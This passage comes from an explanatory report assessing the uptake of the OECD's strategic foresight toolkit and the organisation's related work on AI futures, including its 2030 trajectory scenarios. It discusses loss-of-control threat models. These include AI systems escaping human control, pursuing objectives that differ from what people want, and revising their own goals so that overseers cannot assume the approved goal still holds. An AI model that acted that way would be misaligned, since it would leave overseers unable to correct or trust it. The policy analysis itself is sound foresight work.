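No pilot is known to have used the AI disruption, and quite possibly none did. If each partner had picked two of the 25 disruptions at random, the chance that at least one partner picked AI would be about one in three. The toolkit's history may lower the odds further. In January 2023 Trish Lavery, an OECD foresight analyst, spoke at the Institute for the Future, a research organisation in California. The announcement of her talk, *Improving international policy with strategic foresight*, describes a toolkit she was developing to stress-test countries' climate strategies. If the pilots date from that period, the partners were probably testing net-zero plans against the earlier list of disruptions, which may not have included AI escaping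 human control.

The favourable result is also about the process, and a ministry can run a rigorous workshop without changing its strategy. Better evidence would be the text of a strategy before and after the workshop, with the reason for each change, and a later check on whether the changes were still in place after the next budget. An outside assessor would help, because the OECD and its partners have an interest in a good result.

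### Mentions, workshops and changes of policy

Most of the visible response since publication has been brief mentions of the toolkit. Kaivo-Oja (2025) called it a "landmark initiative" in *What OECD’s New ’Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy’ Include?*, a post published on the Finland Futures Research Centre's blog on 2 June 2025. The University of Turku classes the post as popular writing. It shows that the toolkit had reached foresight specialists, but it is not an evaluation. The Living Library, an online collection of work on governance, only reprinted the OECD's abstract.

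A Latvian government website carries the toolkit's reference list under a Latvian heading, which suggests that someone has translated at least part of the text. The OECD's licence allows translations if they cite the original, identify any changes and include a notice that the original text prevails. A translation would not show that any Latvian officials had run a workshop.

The OECD also promotes the toolkit. In January 2026, its senior counsellor for strategic foresight presented it to the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the European Union on behalf of employers, workers and other groups. The slides, *Strategic Foresight in Geopolitics* (Kierzenkowski, 2026), show *Tech Titans* and *Rising Authoritarianism* as examples but not the disruption of AI escaping human control, which is unsurprising because the hearing was about geopolitics.

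According to the slides, the policy options for today, which would prepare a government for a disruption, draw on OECD research. The options for the future are for use after the disruption has happened, which here would mean after a government had lost control of an AI system, and Kierzenkowski labels them speculative.

Outside the OECD's own publication, there is no known record of a named government running the full five-step process or changing a policy as a result. This is only weak evidence that none has, because ministries rarely publish notes on the weaknesses of their own plans, and many long-term strategies are revised only every few years.

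Some governments have used other OECD advice on foresight. An OECD assessment of foresight work in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, informed the Flemish government's guide for officials, *Strategic Foresight in Flanders*. The guide recommends foresight for stress-testing current systems, among other purposes. This shows the OECD influencing how a government organises foresight, but it is not an example of a government using the toolkit.

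### How governments use foresight

The OECD's research suggests that limited use of the toolkit would be normal. *Towards anticipatory governance guidelines for public sector organisations* (Tõnurist and Orlik, 2025) reports that systematic use of anticipatory governance, which combines strategic foresight with experimentation and innovation, is "not widespread" in government. It also reports that anticipatory governance processes are poorly connected with policy development. The paper came out in May 2025, so it describes the conditions in which the OECD released the toolkit and cannot show what difference the toolkit made.

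Tõnurist and Orlik also set out what a public organisation needs for foresight to work. The toolkit can supply some of this, including research on trends and a process that involves many people. The organisation itself has to provide other things, such as support from leaders and permanent structures. Without that support, a junior team could run an excellent workshop on the AI disruption and still fail to interest anyone who controls a budget.

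Lithuania shows how political change could interrupt the work even after a government has committed to it. The country has a long-term strategy, LT2050, and the OECD's *Assessing the anticipatory innovation governance context in Lithuania, Italy and Malta* describes a fundamental shift towards thinking about the future. But people across the ministries were concerned that changes of leadership could disrupt policy continuity and the actions LT2050 calls for. The ministries also needed a lasting ability to check how well strategies would hold up. The invented grid plan would face the same problem, because its rule for returning a region to manual control would be of little use in 2041 if a new minister dropped the drills in 2031.

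Finance ministries matter particularly because they decide whether other ministries can pay for precautions. In December 2025, France's development agency (AFD) held a workshop with the OECD on climate and nature scenarios. The workshop summary (AFD, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which around 70% of finance ministries had not yet built physical climate pathways (projections of changes such as heat and flooding) into their policy frameworks. Central banks and the financial sector were making more use of scenarios.

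Climate scientists can give finance ministries decades of data and models. Nothing comparable exists for loss of control over AI, so it would be surprising if finance ministries were further ahead on that than on climate change.

The OECD has started to address the shortage of skills. Kierzenkowski describes a training academy in which public officials spend a year applying foresight to real policy problems, with support from OECD specialists and a group of peers. This could do more than a single workshop to build the lasting ability that Lithuania needs. It is unclear from the slides whether participants will use the toolkit.

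### The Expert Group on AI Futures

The OECD has done its more detailed work on AI separately from the toolkit. The Expert Group on AI Futures is a joint initiative of the Strategic Foresight Unit and OECD.AI, the organisation's AI policy arm. It belongs to a programme, described in the OECD's *Anticipating and managing emerging global transformations*, that also covers biotechnology. This appears to be the programme that the OECD (2023) earlier presented as work on "existential risks". The newer title is broader and can cover benefits as well as risks.

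The group began in 2023, two years before the toolkit came out. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) reports that in September 2023 members discussed early results from a survey on the possible benefits and risks of AI and on solutions. A survey like this is a good way to collect concerns that officials might miss, but it is a poor measure of what AI experts in general believe, since the OECD chose the members and they helped shape the questions by commenting on a draft.

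A scenario exercise followed in November 2023. The group, co-chaired by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi and by Michael Schönstein, reviewed its work at its fifth meeting in June 2024. According to the OECD (2024) summary of the meeting, members had imagined desirable and undesirable futures, then looked for ways to reach the good ones and actions that could help avoid the bad ones. This is close to back-casting, the better method for examining a permanent loss of control.

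The group's research, discussions and survey fed into the OECD's November 2024 report on potential AI risks, benefits and policy imperatives. The OECD's *AI’s potential futures* summarises its ten benefits, ten risks and ten policy priorities. Several of the risks are ways in which people could lose control or fail to notice that they were losing it:

- Developers may give a system objectives that do not match what people want. The OECD's example is a recruitment tool that learns to repeat past discrimination, but it adds that the consequences could be catastrophic as AI becomes more autonomous.
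- Companies and countries racing each other may put speed before safety.
- People may be unable to understand a system's decisions, which makes harmful behaviour harder to find and correct.
- Governments may fail to keep up with the technology.

The toolkit's disruptions have little room for causes, so a workshop group could add possible ones from this list. A group that knew the cause could choose better triggers. If the problem was racing, for instance, a ministry might watch for a supplier cutting its testing time.

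The report also includes benefits, such as faster scientific discovery and better health care, that a government would give up if it avoided AI altogether. One of its priorities relevant to control is international co-operation on safety standards, so that no company or country gains by cutting corners. The OECD also wants governments to invest more in AI foresight, because some developments may be difficult or impossible to reverse.

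Another paper, the OECD's *Steering AI's future* (2025), covers how governments should organise themselves to do this. It applies the five elements of an OECD framework for governing emerging technologies to AI, illustrating each with existing initiatives. The framework is separate from the toolkit and its five steps.

### Four paths for AI to 2030

On 3 February 2026, Hobbs and five colleagues published a study of AI trajectories to 2030, the OECD's most detailed look at the technology itself. They reviewed research, interviewed experts and extended past trends to produce four scenarios. One measure they used is task length, the time a person would need for a task that an AI system can complete. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, could complete 26-minute software tasks 80% of the time and 137-minute tasks half the time.

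| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What it needs from people | Assumed growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but not reliably | Detailed instructions, context and checking | Doubles once more, then stops |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Clear tasks, guidance and review of important decisions | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last |
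| Progress continues | Many professional digital tasks that take people a month | Broad directions and limits | Doubles every seven months |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | Collaboration where necessary | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |

Small differences in the last column have large effects. Starting from 26 minutes in August 2025, task length would reach roughly 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks, by mid-2030 if it doubled every seven months. If each doubling took 30% longer than the one before, it would reach only about 12 hours.

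The accelerating path cannot sensibly be extended indefinitely. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (7 months, then 6.3, then about 5.7), so all the doublings together would take no more than 70 months, and task length would become infinite in 2031. Hobbs and colleagues stop the calculation at tasks of one month, beyond which they assume the measure is no longer useful. They call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary, and find that this scenario could arrive in 2027 if doublings speed up by 30% each time, or take until 2034 at 3%.

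The study assigns no probabilities to its four scenarios because there was too little evidence to rule any out. The experts consulted for it had little confidence that they could predict the pace of progress. But the study uses information only up to October 2025, and the scenario with the least progress already looks out of date. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

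The study is about what AI will be able to do, while the toolkit's disruption is about whether people can still control it. A very capable system might remain easy to correct, but the table shows people's role shrinking from checking the work to setting broad limits. In the accelerating scenario, AI systems also revise their own goals when circumstances change, so an official who approved the original goal could not assume the system was still pursuing it.

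Hobbs and colleagues also describe eight variants, including AI that acts only digitally and AI with poor memory. These could make a workshop on loss of control more specific. Digital-only AI might shut down a power grid through its software but would still need people to repair a transformer, which would give the government some leverage. The dates also fit well, since the study ends in 2030, when the toolkit's period begins.

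### Whether the AI work builds on the toolkit

Some of the same people worked on the toolkit and the trajectories study. Hobbs and Docherty both worked on the study from the Strategic Foresight Unit, and Kierzenkowski gave it strategic direction. Docherty had earlier led the OECD's net-zero project, from which the toolkit grew. Ideas could easily have passed between the projects, but the study does not cite the toolkit. It does cite other OECD foresight work, a 2024 paper on the global governance of AI.

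The toolkit, in turn, does not cite the November 2024 report, even though that was the OECD's fullest treatment of future AI risks at the time. The Expert Group cannot have grown out of the toolkit, because the group is two years older. There is therefore no evidence that the toolkit's AI disruption shaped the OECD's other work on AI.

The trajectories study has a better-documented link with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to a notice published with the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the study contributed to the report's safety assessment. Hobbs and colleagues also thank Bengio and members of the report's writing team for their help with the study.
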